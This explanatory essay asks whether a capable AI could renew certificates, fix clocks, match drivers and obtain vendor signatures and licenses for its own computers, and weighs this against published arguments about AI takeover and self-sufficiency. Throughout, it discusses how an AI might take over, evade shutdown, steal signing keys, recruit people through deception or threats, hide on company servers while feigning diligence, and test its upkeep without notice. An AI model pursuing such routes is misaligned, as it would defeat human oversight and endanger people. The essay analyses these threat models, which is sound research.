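# Could a capable AI handle the non-physical upkeep of its own computers?

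## What computers need besides power and repairs

Non-physical upkeep is the work of keeping computers usable that doesn't require touching them. It includes renewing certificates (signed, dated statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a named machine or organization), keeping clocks accurate and replacing old software. It also includes maintaining drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control devices such as GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation). Data center staff do much of this work, and outside companies supply some of what they need, such as signatures, licenses and registrations.

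Takeover skepticism here means the view that an AI is unlikely to seize lasting control from humanity because it depends on people to keep running. The familiar examples of that dependence are physical, such as power stations, chip factories and technicians who swap failed parts. If an AI could do all the non-physical upkeep of its own computers, the argument from dependence would rest on physical work alone. If some of that upkeep also needs people whom the AI does not control, the argument might hold even after robots had learned to run the machinery.

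### How a machine checks a certificate

Machines at almost every layer of a data center use certificates to prove their identity. Such a machine has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. A certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate that states the machine's name and public key. The machine on the other end of the connection can check the CA's signature even if the two have never connected before.

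A higher authority has often signed the authority's own certificate, and so on upward, forming a chain. The chain must lead to a key that the checking machine already accepts. The Network Working Group, in an informational document on certificate chains, calls this key a trust anchor. A machine's trust list is the set of authorities it accepts.

Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, set down the standard procedure for checking a chain, and T1T's *Certificate Chain and Certification Path Validation* restates its main conditions. For a chain of n certificates:

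- the trust anchor issued certificate 1;
- certificate n is the one that the machine wants to check;
- for every x from 1 to n − 1, the subject of certificate x is the issuer of certificate x + 1;
- every certificate in the chain was valid at the time in question.

The machine also verifies each signature with the public key of the issuer above it.

A computer also needs a correct clock, because every certificate has a start date and an end date. In BoringSSL (2026), a cryptographic library that Google maintains, the routine that checks these dates compares them with the time supplied by the calling program and cannot detect whether that time is wrong. A machine whose clock is a year fast will reject certificates with months left on them, and one whose clock has reset to its factory setting will reject most certificates as not yet valid. An error message in *Kubernetes certificate expiry*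 shows a certificate rejected because the machine's time was the morning of April 24, 2026, and the certificate had expired on the afternoon of April 23. The administrator could no longer reach the cluster.

### One cluster, from the chip up

A cluster of GPU servers that trains and runs AI models needs some upkeep on fixed dates, some because of slow drift, and some only because another part has changed.

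Even a processor can need maintenance by a deadline. Dell's *PowerEdge* notice on AMD's EPYC 7002 server chips describes a flaw that may make a core stop responding about 1,044 days after the last reboot. ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC 7002 Rome CPUs Hang After Less Than 3 Years* quotes AMD's entry, which recommends disabling one of the chip's sleep states or rebooting before then, and says AMD plans no fix. The operator has to know about the flaw and restart the machines in time, but needs nothing from anyone outside.

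Firmware is the software built into a device that starts and controls it. NCSC Ireland's *HPE Advisory* (2019) warned that certain Hewlett Packard Enterprise storage drives would fail and lose their data after 32,768 hours of operation (about three years and nine months) unless the operator installed newer firmware. A common type of counter overflows at 32,768, which is 2 to the power of 15, so the cause was probably a programming error rather than wear. HPE reports that it learned of such defects from its suppliers, so the operator depended on at least two companies. Many devices also accept new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it.

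Firmware also controls which software starts next. Under Secure Boot, a security feature of most modern servers, the firmware keeps a database of accepted certificates and starts only software with a matching signature. According to Red Hat, which distributes the Linux operating system, the firmware checks a small first program called the shim, the shim checks the bootloader and the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the process halts if a signature fails. Microsoft signs its own software and also signs the shim for Linux distributors. One of the certificates behind those signatures, issued in 2011, expired in June 2026.

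After that date, an old shim still starts as long as the 2011 certificate stays in the firmware's database and nobody revokes it. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that Windows machines will also keep starting, but will get no new protections for the early part of startup. An expiry date stops a running system only if some program compares it with a clock and acts on the result. In June, however, Microsoft lost the ability to sign anything new with the old key. Future shims will be signed only with its 2023 key, and a machine will accept them only if its database holds the 2023 certificate. Hardware vendors supply that database update, and according to Red Hat certain HP and Fujitsu machines cannot yet receive it.

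NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, promises in its *Driver Lifecycle* to provide fixes for one year for an ordinary production version of its data center driver and for three years for a long-term version. A driver doesn't stop working when that period ends. But new versions come often, at an average of two a month across NVIDIA's drivers, according to Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates*.

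Compatibility is the larger burden at this layer, because an operator who updates one layer may have to update two others. NVIDIA's *Version 595.58.03(Linux)/595.97(Windows)* (2026), the release notes for a March 2026 driver, lists several incompatibilities between neighboring layers. The driver fails to initialize on some Hopper-generation GPUs if their firmware is older than a stated version. It works only with recent versions of NVIDIA's monitoring tool. With one Red Hat kernel, a networking package lacks a component, so the program that sets up the links between GPUs fails at startup. An older kernel does not have this problem.

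The operating system needs security fixes from its distributor, and it needs the right time. A server's clock drifts, so the server corrects it over the network from a more accurate clock, usually through the Network Time Protocol. Sudden corrections also cause problems. Red Hat's *Responsive restarts and security certificates* explains that MicroShift, its cluster software for small devices, restarts after any clock change of more than 10 seconds, because some of its components may otherwise stop working properly.

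Cluster software turns separate servers into one system. Kubernetes, which is open source and widely used, assigns work to machines, and its components prove their identity to each other with certificates. According to Kubernetes' *Certificate Management with kubeadm*, the manual for its standard setup tool, these certificates last one year by default and the cluster's own certificate authority lasts ten. If the one-year certificates expire, new programs fail to start and the logs fill with certificate errors, as Juniper's *Renew kubeadm-managed Certificates Manually* describes. The setup tool renews them whenever the cluster's control machines are upgraded, so an operator who upgrades at least once a year may never see the problem. One command renews them between upgrades. Replacing the ten-year authority takes more work because the tool doesn't do it automatically. MicroShift renews both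 its one-year and its ten-year certificates when it restarts, without contacting any outside company.

Commercial products at the same layer add license checks, which limit or stop a product unless it has a valid license from the vendor, usually one with an expiry date. NVIDIA offers a free one-year license for Base Command Manager, its program for setting up and managing clusters. Customers must request a renewal each year, for as long as NVIDIA keeps the offer open. First-time applicants register with a business email address, and a person at NVIDIA must approve the request if the company's name does not match the email domain. According to Virtuozzo's *Updating the license*, the license for the company's cluster software renews automatically as long as it is active on the vendor's licensing server and the cluster can reach that server.

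The network between the machines has its own management software. According to NVIDIA's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation*, a new installation comes with a 60-day evaluation license. When that expires, the software blocks the interface that other programs use to control it until the operator installs a new license file. The files come from the same NVIDIA web portal that issues licenses for Base Command Manager and two other network products, so several layers of the cluster depend on one website for their licenses.

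The cluster also depends on agreements with outside parties. A domain name lasts as long as someone pays a registrar, the company that registers and renews it. Ordinary browsers and devices accept certificates only from public certificate authorities, which issue them for shorter and shorter terms. Software downloads, source code storage and payment often run on another party's machines, and that party can end the service at will.

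### Why a task may be hard to do alone

The tasks above differ less in their technical difficulty than in what the operator must have in order to do them.

Matching a driver to a kernel and a firmware version takes skill but doesn't require anyone's permission. The operator reads the notes and tests combinations until one works. If an AI fails at such a task, a more capable AI may succeed.

Restarting a server before day 1,044, correcting its clock or renewing a Kubernetes certificate takes short commands, but running them requires administrative control of the machines. By default, the key that signs Kubernetes certificates is stored in a directory on the cluster's control machines, where only administrators can use it.

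Some tasks require a secret that someone else holds, such as Microsoft's signing key for the shim. Operators can create the same condition inside their own cluster. Kubernetes has a mode in which the certificate authority's private key is never stored on the cluster's disks. The machines can then prepare certificate requests but cannot sign them, so the certificates that identify individual servers stop renewing automatically unless an outside signer takes over. Skill gives an AI little direct help, because nobody knows a practical way to work out a well-made private key from its public half. The AI could still try to steal the key or persuade its holder to help.

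Other tasks need another party's recognition or service. Anyone can create a certificate authority in a few minutes, but strangers' browsers will reject its certificates, even if the cryptography is sound, because the authority is not on their trust lists. Registering a domain and renewing a license through the vendor's server also depend on another party.

One task can involve several of these obstacles, and the obstacle can depend on which machine does the checking. Suppose the old authority's key is lost. On machines the operator administers, a new key and a new entry in each trust list are enough, so the missing secret becomes a matter of control. On devices with a manufacturer's built-in check that no administrator can alter, or on machines that belong to other people, the obstacle is still a missing secret or a missing recognition.

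### Owner and tenant

An AI's administrative control over its computers depends on where it runs. An AI in an owner's position controls the physical servers at every layer that their makers leave open, including the firmware settings, the operating system, the trust lists and the clock. It doesn't need legal title, so an AI that had gained full control of a company's data center would count. A tenant rents capacity from a cloud provider, typically as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical ones. The provider controls the account, the physical hosts and every layer beneath the tenant's operating system.

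The tenant has less upkeep to do, because the provider replaces drives and updates the hosts' firmware, but it also has less information about the hardware. NVIDIA's *Version 570.211.01(Linux)* (2026) describes a fault in which some older GPUs, on certain server platforms, can silently corrupt data that they send directly to each other. The driver switches on a correction when it detects the affected hardware, but inside a virtual machine it may be unable to detect the real hardware layout and may leave the correction off. The Secure Boot change also looks less harmless for a tenant. Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate updates for Linux on Azure virtual machines* (2026) warns Azure customers that Linux machines with Secure Boot switched on might have trouble starting if nobody updates their certificates in time. The provider can also end the tenancy by closing the account, even if the tenant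 has kept its certificates up to date.

### Three situations

The outside parties may still serve the AI, refuse to serve it, or no longer exist. They may still serve it because they approve of it, do not know what it is, or have not yet acted, and renewing a license then only means filling in a form. If they refuse, the AI gets no new licenses, signatures or registrations, and opponents can revoke its certificates, cancel its accounts and warn others. If they no longer exist, as after a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody signs, renews or sells anything, and the AI has no vendor to pay or deceive. However, nobody revokes anything either, and the AI has less need for recognition because there are no strangers whose browsers must accept its certificates. A public certificate that an AI needs to earn money online in the first situation may be worthless to it in the third, but a drive that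 fails at 32,768 hours without a firmware update fails in all three.

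## The case that dependence on people holds an AI back

The argument from dependence is clearest in the last of these situations, where the people who kept the AI's computers running are dead. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, made this argument in a short post, also published on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. TAI means transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale.

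### Killing everyone as suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied in the post that both sides can lose a conflict, and that if everyone died tomorrow, the AI would probably die too.

An AI that killed the people who supply its power and chips would destroy the system that sustains it. People run the power plants, and others make replacements for the parts of the grid that break. GPUs last about five to seven years by AI Impacts' estimate, and the supply chain for advanced ones is among the most complicated ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are spread across the world. Much of what their engineers know isn't written down. They learned it through apprenticeship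 and experience, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself, but the AI couldn't be confident of rebuilding its whole supply chain until it had tried. Killing everyone first would therefore mean risking its future on untested skills. Dexterous robots would reduce that risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

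According to AI Impacts, the AI wouldn't test its skills first because people could see the tests. This is the most important step in its argument. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it is much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. People might even ask the AI to demonstrate its skills, for instance by designing von Neumann probes (machines that travel through space and build copies of themselves), but AI Impacts considers that request obviously dangerous.

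The AI might instead enslave the people who have the skills, or persuade them to help, until it has learned the skills itself. AI Impacts thinks this would be significantly harder than persuading a small, chosen group, because the AI would need all of the relevant people, who live all over the world. Or the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI with long-term goals would care, because it has to exist to pursue them, and that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do the same.

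One commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have secured its independence. This doesn't defeat the argument, because the AI would have had to build that independence while people were still alive to notice. But they would also have to recognize it as a threat. If a company had asked an AI to run its chip factory, no one would be alarmed to see the AI making chips.

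The argument also applies only to an AI that kills everyone, or at least everyone it needs. It doesn't rule out an AI that takes control and keeps the power plants staffed. Even people who worry about takeover accept the argument within that limit. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote in January 2026 that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would destroy themselves too.

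### Lee's forecast

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that, with their physical infrastructure, could survive and keep multiplying if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, debated when it might arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

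Lee says these numbers are hard to pin down and rest partly on intuition from his reporting. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along sidewalks. The robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo's self-driving taxis now work too, and he expects them to take years more to replace most human drivers.

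Lee expects humanoid robots to be harder still. Today's models can walk and pick things up, but he thinks their hands are far cruder than human hands, and they wear out quickly. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Once a good prototype exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make the 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots that could replace people.

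Until then, Lee thinks, companies will mostly pair specialized robots with people. The robots might do 95 to 99% of a job, while a person carries the parts over or fixes the machine when it breaks. The remaining work is spread all over the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine. Lee's rough guess is that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people for such work, and Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on about that many.

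Lee also argues that an AI could lack the practical knowledge of chip workers. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. An AI would face the same gap unless someone had already recorded that knowledge or trained AI systems to do the work. Lee allows that this might happen, and he admits he doesn't know the chip industry well enough to have a strong view about automating it.

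His skepticism is about the present state of robotics. He says that if companies began making large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoid robots, even with poor hands, he would take it as a sign that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon.

Lee concedes that an AI could run a whole society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He hopes that people wouldn't put up with it. On his account, then, an AI could take over while it still depended on people, and their refusal would be the main obstacle.

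### Other skeptics

Lee had made a related argument earlier in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots, he argued, could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. When readers objected that an AI could hire people, he asked them to imagine one trying to build an army with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. It would need a permit for any large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Its workers would figure out what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, it would have to build ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he couldn't, but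 he and AI Impacts both expect the physical preparations to expose the AI.

Replies to readers of another essay in Understanding AI, apparently also by Lee, extend this argument to gathering knowledge. An organization's know-how is scattered among its workers, some of whom couldn't put what they know into words. If a stranger began asking employees oddly specific questions, their company would probably notice and tell them to stop answering.

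Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, and two colleagues looked for ways an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, May 2025), he writes that they concluded an AI would fail without four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people to support it. It would need the last of these during the attempt itself, because some people would survive the initial attack and it would have to keep running to kill them. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

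Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes the more general point that "intelligence is not the same as power". He suggests that tighter security at AI companies and laboratories could block an AI's plans, and that billions of other AI agents might oppose it. He doesn't argue that an AI would need people for its upkeep, but his examples usefully add to the physical ones, because good security can stop a very intelligent attacker, even one with plenty of robots.

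### Where non-physical upkeep appears

These skeptics write almost entirely about physical work. AI Impacts, Lee in his debate with Cotra, and Vermeer in his article never mention certificates, software licenses or signing keys. Some remarks on other subjects come close. Lee mentions a factory permit, which only an outside party can grant, but he uses it to show that officials would become suspicious. His example of machine settings concerns knowledge rather than labor, but only the knowledge needed to run a chip factory. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarizes the RAND team's last condition as the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers", which could include system administrators as well as electricians.

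A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* imagined a fairly weak AI that seizes many data centers and causes a disaster without thinking through the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is left to answer its calls, and it fails because parts of its system still relied on human input. He doesn't say which parts, so the cause could be non-physical, such as an expired license, or physical, such as a broken power transformer.

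### A version built on dates and keys

A skeptic could build a non-physical version of the argument from the upkeep tasks themselves, starting with the number of deadlines, although none of the writers above has done so. A single cluster has several deadlines, and a large operator has many clusters and thousands of machines. These deadlines are also more dangerous than ordinary wear in one respect. Worn parts tend to fail at different times, so an operator loses a few machines and replaces them, but certificates created on the same day all expire together.

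With enough deadlines, even a careful operator will miss one. If an operator has N renewals and independently misses each with probability p, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 500 renewals a year and a 99.9% success rate, both invented for illustration, that chance is about 39% in the first year and about 92% over five years. In practice the misses wouldn't be independent, since one faulty renewal program could miss hundreds at once.

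One missed maintenance task can also stop a whole system. If an expired certificate locked an AI out of its cluster, as happened to the Kubernetes administrator, the AI might lose access to the tools it needed for the repair. If it was running on that cluster, it might stop too, and nobody would be there to restart it unless another copy was running elsewhere.

Finally, signing keys give the non-physical version of the argument an advantage over Lee's. Better robots would weaken his case, but they would not reveal a manufacturer's key, and neither would greater intelligence. A vendor can also refuse a signature remotely, without having to fight for control of the building.

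However, the non-physical version of this argument can't use AI Impacts' most important step, because an AI can practice most non-physical upkeep without anyone noticing. It could set the clock forward on a spare copy of its cluster, or disconnect the copy from the internet, and see what stopped working. This would look like ordinary testing, and a company might well pay the AI to do it. The AI would learn how to do the upkeep and which outside services it still needed. It would not gain a signature or license that only the vendor can issue, so the argument has to rest mainly on those.

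### What this version has to assume

For any given upkeep task to hold an AI back, all of the following must be true:

- **The lapse stops something the AI needs.** Many don't, including the expiry of the 2011 Secure Boot certificate.
- **The AI can't change the check.** This is likeliest where the manufacturer built the check into the device.
- **The AI can't get what the check requires.** It must be unable to buy, steal or trick its way to the signature or license, and unable to store up enough beforehand.
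- **The AI can't do without the product.** If it can switch to open-source software or other hardware, or keep using the old version, the vendor's refusal costs it little.
- **The AI can't recover from the failure.** In the example above, if only one miss in a hundred did permanent damage, the chance of such damage over five years would fall from 92% to about 2.5%.
- **The failure comes before a physical one.** If the power would have failed first anyway, the expired license adds nothing to the skeptic's case.

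A skeptic needs only one task that meets all six conditions and stops something the AI can't survive without. Many deadlines help the skeptic's case mainly by providing more candidate tasks, but one false condition is enough to rule a task out.

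## The case that a capable AI would absorb these tasks or would not need to

People answer the argument from dependence in two ways. Some say a capable enough AI could do the work itself. Others say it wouldn't have to, because people would keep doing the work, whether or not they knew they were working for an AI. Most people who give either answer, like the skeptics, have power plants and chip factories in mind. Non-physical upkeep is a harder test for both answers in one respect, because some of it requires a signature or a registration as well as skill and labor.

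### Cotra's milestone

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone because she thought the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) had become too vague to argue about. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that some people already applied the term to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. She disagreed, but she didn't find the dispute very interesting and wanted a test that would be harder to weaken.

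Her test is whether the AIs could keep multiplying if every human died. It covers the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace all of this. They might make their first new copies by shrinking their software so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations. To keep growing after that, they would need science and technology that humans don't have.

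Certificates and drivers don't appear in this account, but the definition implicitly covers them, because an AI population that lost its clusters to an expired certificate would not keep multiplying. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said explicitly that self-sufficient AIs would need neither cognitive nor physical work from people.

Cotra's main forecast for a self-sufficient AI population is ten years, but she thinks one might arrive within five years of her post. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she writes, the AIs could probably keep living and growing for centuries. She bases the ten-year forecast on her expectations that companies will automate the physical and software work in parallel and that AI will become much more intelligent overall. The forecast isn't independent evidence that upkeep is easy, because any AI that meets her definition of self-sufficient can already handle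 its own upkeep.

Lee's forecast is much longer than Cotra's, but it doesn't contradict her about software. According to Cotra, he wrote on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He expected it to lack enough robot bodies.

### Being able to do the work and being allowed to

Cotra distinguishes what an AI could do from what people have set it up to do. Suppose an AI could run every power plant through robots, but companies still employed people there. If those people died, the AI might struggle to build and place enough robots before the grid failed, although she allows that it might find a creative solution.

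She expects this gap to be short. Once AIs can handle every part of their own production, she thinks AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-making equipment will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can, and if a supplier moves too slowly, they can try to take over its work. However, she calls the length of the delay an open research problem.

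A capable AI could take over non-physical upkeep, such as renewing certificates, once someone gave it administrative access, which might take an afternoon. Physical upkeep would require someone to build robots first. A company that wanted its AI to run a data center could therefore hand over the non-physical work long before the physical work.

But a company could also withhold the access at little cost. Requiring one person to approve each use of a signing key would give up almost none of the savings from automation, while keeping people in its power plants would give up most of them. The commercial pressure behind Cotra's forecast is weakest for these last approvals, so a few of them might survive in an otherwise automated data center.

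The tasks that still depend on people might also be hard to find. Cotra expects a period in which people still do scattered tasks and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. A person could easily remain responsible for a task that comes up once in ten years, such as replacing a Kubernetes certificate authority, without anyone recognizing it as a dependence on people.

### Learning the work and putting it off

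Lee worried that much of what chip workers know is unwritten. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems to do that work, because automating it is profitable. Cotra also argued that a more intelligent AI could learn unfamiliar work quickly by reading textbooks and experimenting, even if it did the job badly at first.

Both answers apply better to non-physical upkeep than to chipmaking. Vendors publish manuals and release notes for their drivers and cluster software, so more of the knowledge is written down. Experiments are also cheaper on a spare cluster than in a chip factory.

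Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of minor products in the supply chain that nobody has much reason to automate. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably do that work. She compared it with software, where developers first automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but later automated coding, conversation and essay writing together by training models on a very broad range of material. An AI would also need general ability to handle the obscure parts of a data center, such as a management tool with only a few hundred customers. No company is likely to train an AI specifically for that tool, so the AI would have to work it out from the manual.

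A commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI seeking power would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many. The commenter argued that the post overstated the AI's difficulties and missed "obvious partial mitigations" because it wasn't written from the perspective of an AI that wanted to solve them.

The comment doesn't list any such steps, which makes it weaker evidence, but some are easy to think of for non-physical upkeep. An AI could renew every certificate just before it expected trouble, keep its own copies of software packages and manuals, and learn to run its work on hardware from two manufacturers. Each step would give it more time without ending its dependence on outsiders.

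Someone made a similar point in another online discussion, about whether an AI that wanted to survive would ever attack humanity. One participant argued that it would attack only after building an army of robot miners, truckers, mechanics and chip workers. Another replied that, before attacking, the AI would only need to be confident that it could build a chip factory later. Even refueling power plants could wait, perhaps for a long time, if everything except the data centers stopped drawing electricity. The AI would weigh the danger of failing to catch up on the postponed work against the danger that people would shut it down or launch a rival AI while it prepared.

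This weakens AI Impacts' claim that an AI would have to test its whole supply chain before it acted. An AI that expected to be shut down next month might reasonably act without doing so. Non-physical upkeep is also relatively easy to put off safely, because much of it is due on a known date. One-year certificates renewed yesterday will last 364 more days, but an AI can't be sure when a particular transformer will fail.

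### Two robots and a solar panel

A much longer exchange about an AI's survival without people took place in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). The essay discusses scenarios in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

One critic argued that many fears of AI takeover depend on an unstated assumption that a superintelligent AI would find logistics trivial. The critic wrote that robots and solar-powered chips rely on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it.

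A defender of the scenario, apparently Byrnes himself, asked what exactly would break. He imagined that everyone on Earth has suddenly died and one AI remains, as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The AI can run another copy of itself each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, and the robots can build more robots from salvaged parts for the copies to control.

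The defender argued that solar panels can last 30 years and that GPUs reportedly last for decades, far longer than AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven years. The AI would also keep the GPUs cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain usable GPUs and, he thought, large data centers hold hundreds of millions more. If one robot broke, another could repair it. The AI would not be able to make its own chips for a long time, but no people would be left to hurry it. It could also choose simpler methods than human companies use. Electron-beam lithography, for example, draws the pattern on a chip very slowly, but he thought the machines were vastly easier to build than today's most advanced ones. An AI might make up for their slowness by filling enormous warehouses with them, which a company would never do.

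The critic answered that the power plants would break down within weeks or months and the grid within days, and cited two Reddit threads as support. The defender replied that he had put solar panels in the story so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. He granted that many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. The critic then conceded the point and agreed that, under that assumption, an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

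The concession is limited. The critic had thought the AI was on the grid and accepted the conclusion only for an AI off the grid. Earlier, the critic had guessed that AIs that took over without first automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. The critic also expected the first AIs of this kind to need far more computing power than a single chip.

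In a separate discussion of the same scenario, another skeptic suspected that each generation of salvaged robots would be less reliable and precise than the last, and that the process would therefore die out. The scenario's defender in that discussion admitted that a single robot wouldn't get much done and that the AI would be vulnerable to accidents until it had spares.

Nobody in these exchanges mentioned software. A salvaged server might have an encrypted disk and a password that nobody alive knows, and a salvaged GPU needs a driver. Neither would necessarily stop the AI. It would not need the former owner's files, so it could install a copy of the software already running on its first machine. The manufacturer's signed firmware would still be on the GPU and would keep working. A few machines joined by cables need no domain name, public certificate or commercial management software.

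The amount of upkeep depends heavily on how much hardware the AI needs. A human-level AI that fits on one chip, as the defender supposes, would require little more than keeping good copies of working software, while one that runs on thousands of closely linked GPUs, as the critic's view implies, would require most of the upkeep of a modern cluster.

### Where skill is not enough

The argument that a capable AI could handle its own upkeep works well for drivers, clocks, expired internal certificates and poorly documented tools, because it assumes that the AI lacks only skill. Greater skill helps only indirectly when the AI lacks a necessary secret, control or another party's recognition.

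The defender of the solar-panel scenario believes the indirect help would be large. He argues that a superintelligent AI could break into almost every computer system within days or weeks, since even well-funded teams of government hackers fail to keep each other out. It could also earn or steal a lot of money, then get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, threatening or tricking them. If he is right, the AI could gain administrative control of most machines and steal any secret stored on a connected one. The critic replied that defense is easier than attack in computer security, and that an AI caught in the attempt would face severe consequences. Neither discussed a signing key kept on a device with no network connection.

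Greater ability could also make the secret unnecessary. Cotra's self-sufficient population eventually manufactures its own chips, and whoever manufactures a device decides whose signature it will accept. An AI with its own factories would need a signature from NVIDIA or Microsoft only for the machines it had inherited, and only until it had replaced them. That could still take a long time, and if the critic's guess of centuries is roughly right, no inherited machine would last until the replacements arrived.

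### Control before self-sufficiency

Cotra defined her milestone around human extinction, but in Planned Obsolescence she calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control before reaching it, while they still depended on people for important physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret. She therefore argues that developers shouldn't wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place.

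The two people who argued over the solar panel nearly agreed on this. The defender asked why an AI couldn't gain power as Joseph Stalin did, through intelligence and charisma, even though his rivals could in principle have jailed him. The critic replied that Stalin waited a long time, already held a powerful office, and won by making and breaking alliances. The critic added that Stalin didn't have to build a civilization from nothing, because he and his party took over an existing industrial base and other people handled the logistics. The critic expects that a successful AI takeover, if one ever happens, would look much the same.

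An AI that took over a working government or company would find non-physical upkeep far less of a problem, because it would also gain the organization's system administrators, license agreements and vendor accounts. The staff would keep renewing certificates as they had before the takeover.

*The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organization Forethought, also begins with human labor. It divides a future of very rapid industrial growth into three stages: AI directing human workers, then fully autonomous robot factories, then nanotechnology. If that order is right, there would be a period in which AIs made many of the decisions about production while people still did much of the work.

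How exposed the AI would be during that period depends partly on how many people it needed. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra said it matters a great deal whether that number is a million or a thousand. If the AI needed only thousands or hundreds, it might manage with a small group of people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. She also asked whether those people would need their own expertise or could just follow the AI's directions.

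Non-physical upkeep might require very few people, because an AI with enough skill would need them only for their access or legal standing. But those people would be hard to replace. Another miner can take over from one who refuses to work, while only someone who can use the manufacturer's key can sign new firmware, however many other helpers the AI has.

### Looking like an ordinary customer

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes in some detail how an AI might get people to work for it. He doesn't assume superintelligence. Using an earlier report by Cotra, he estimates that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He calculates that this would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

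Karnofsky thinks AIs could find places where they were safe from shutdown, though he agrees that people's ability to unplug servers would make things harder for them. He speculates that they might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, and the authorities might find this very hard to detect because the property would officially belong to humans. He also speculates that the AIs might stay on a company's own servers and pretend to work hard for it.

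Karnofsky is writing about shutdown, but the same arrangements would also handle most upkeep. An ally who rents a server can also register a domain, obtain public certificates and apply for a license from a business email address, and would look like an ordinary customer to the vendor. An AI hidden on a company's servers would need even less help, since the company's staff would already be maintaining the machines.

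In the future that Cold Takes treats as the default, the AIs do not have to recruit anyone. People create huge numbers of AIs and spread them through the economy because it is profitable, while the AIs mostly behave well and wait for an opportunity. During that time, people pay for the upkeep for the same commercial reason.

Even an AI with no allies and no plans for conquest might survive this way. The participant who thought an AI would attack only after building its robot army expected it to live quietly in the cloud instead, keeping a cryptocurrency wallet, earning money through remote work or fraud, and paying its own server bills. The cloud provider would do most of the upkeep. Such an AI would also have a strong interest in human society continuing, so its survival wouldn't by itself bring it closer to control.

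### Informants and refusals

All these arrangements last only as long as the people involved either don't notice the AI or cooperate with it anyway. On LessWrong, Noosphere89 once suggested that developers could perhaps make use of this by giving AIs dependencies similar to those of humans. The reasoning was that no single human can do everything, and everyone's dependence on society limits the harm that one person can do.

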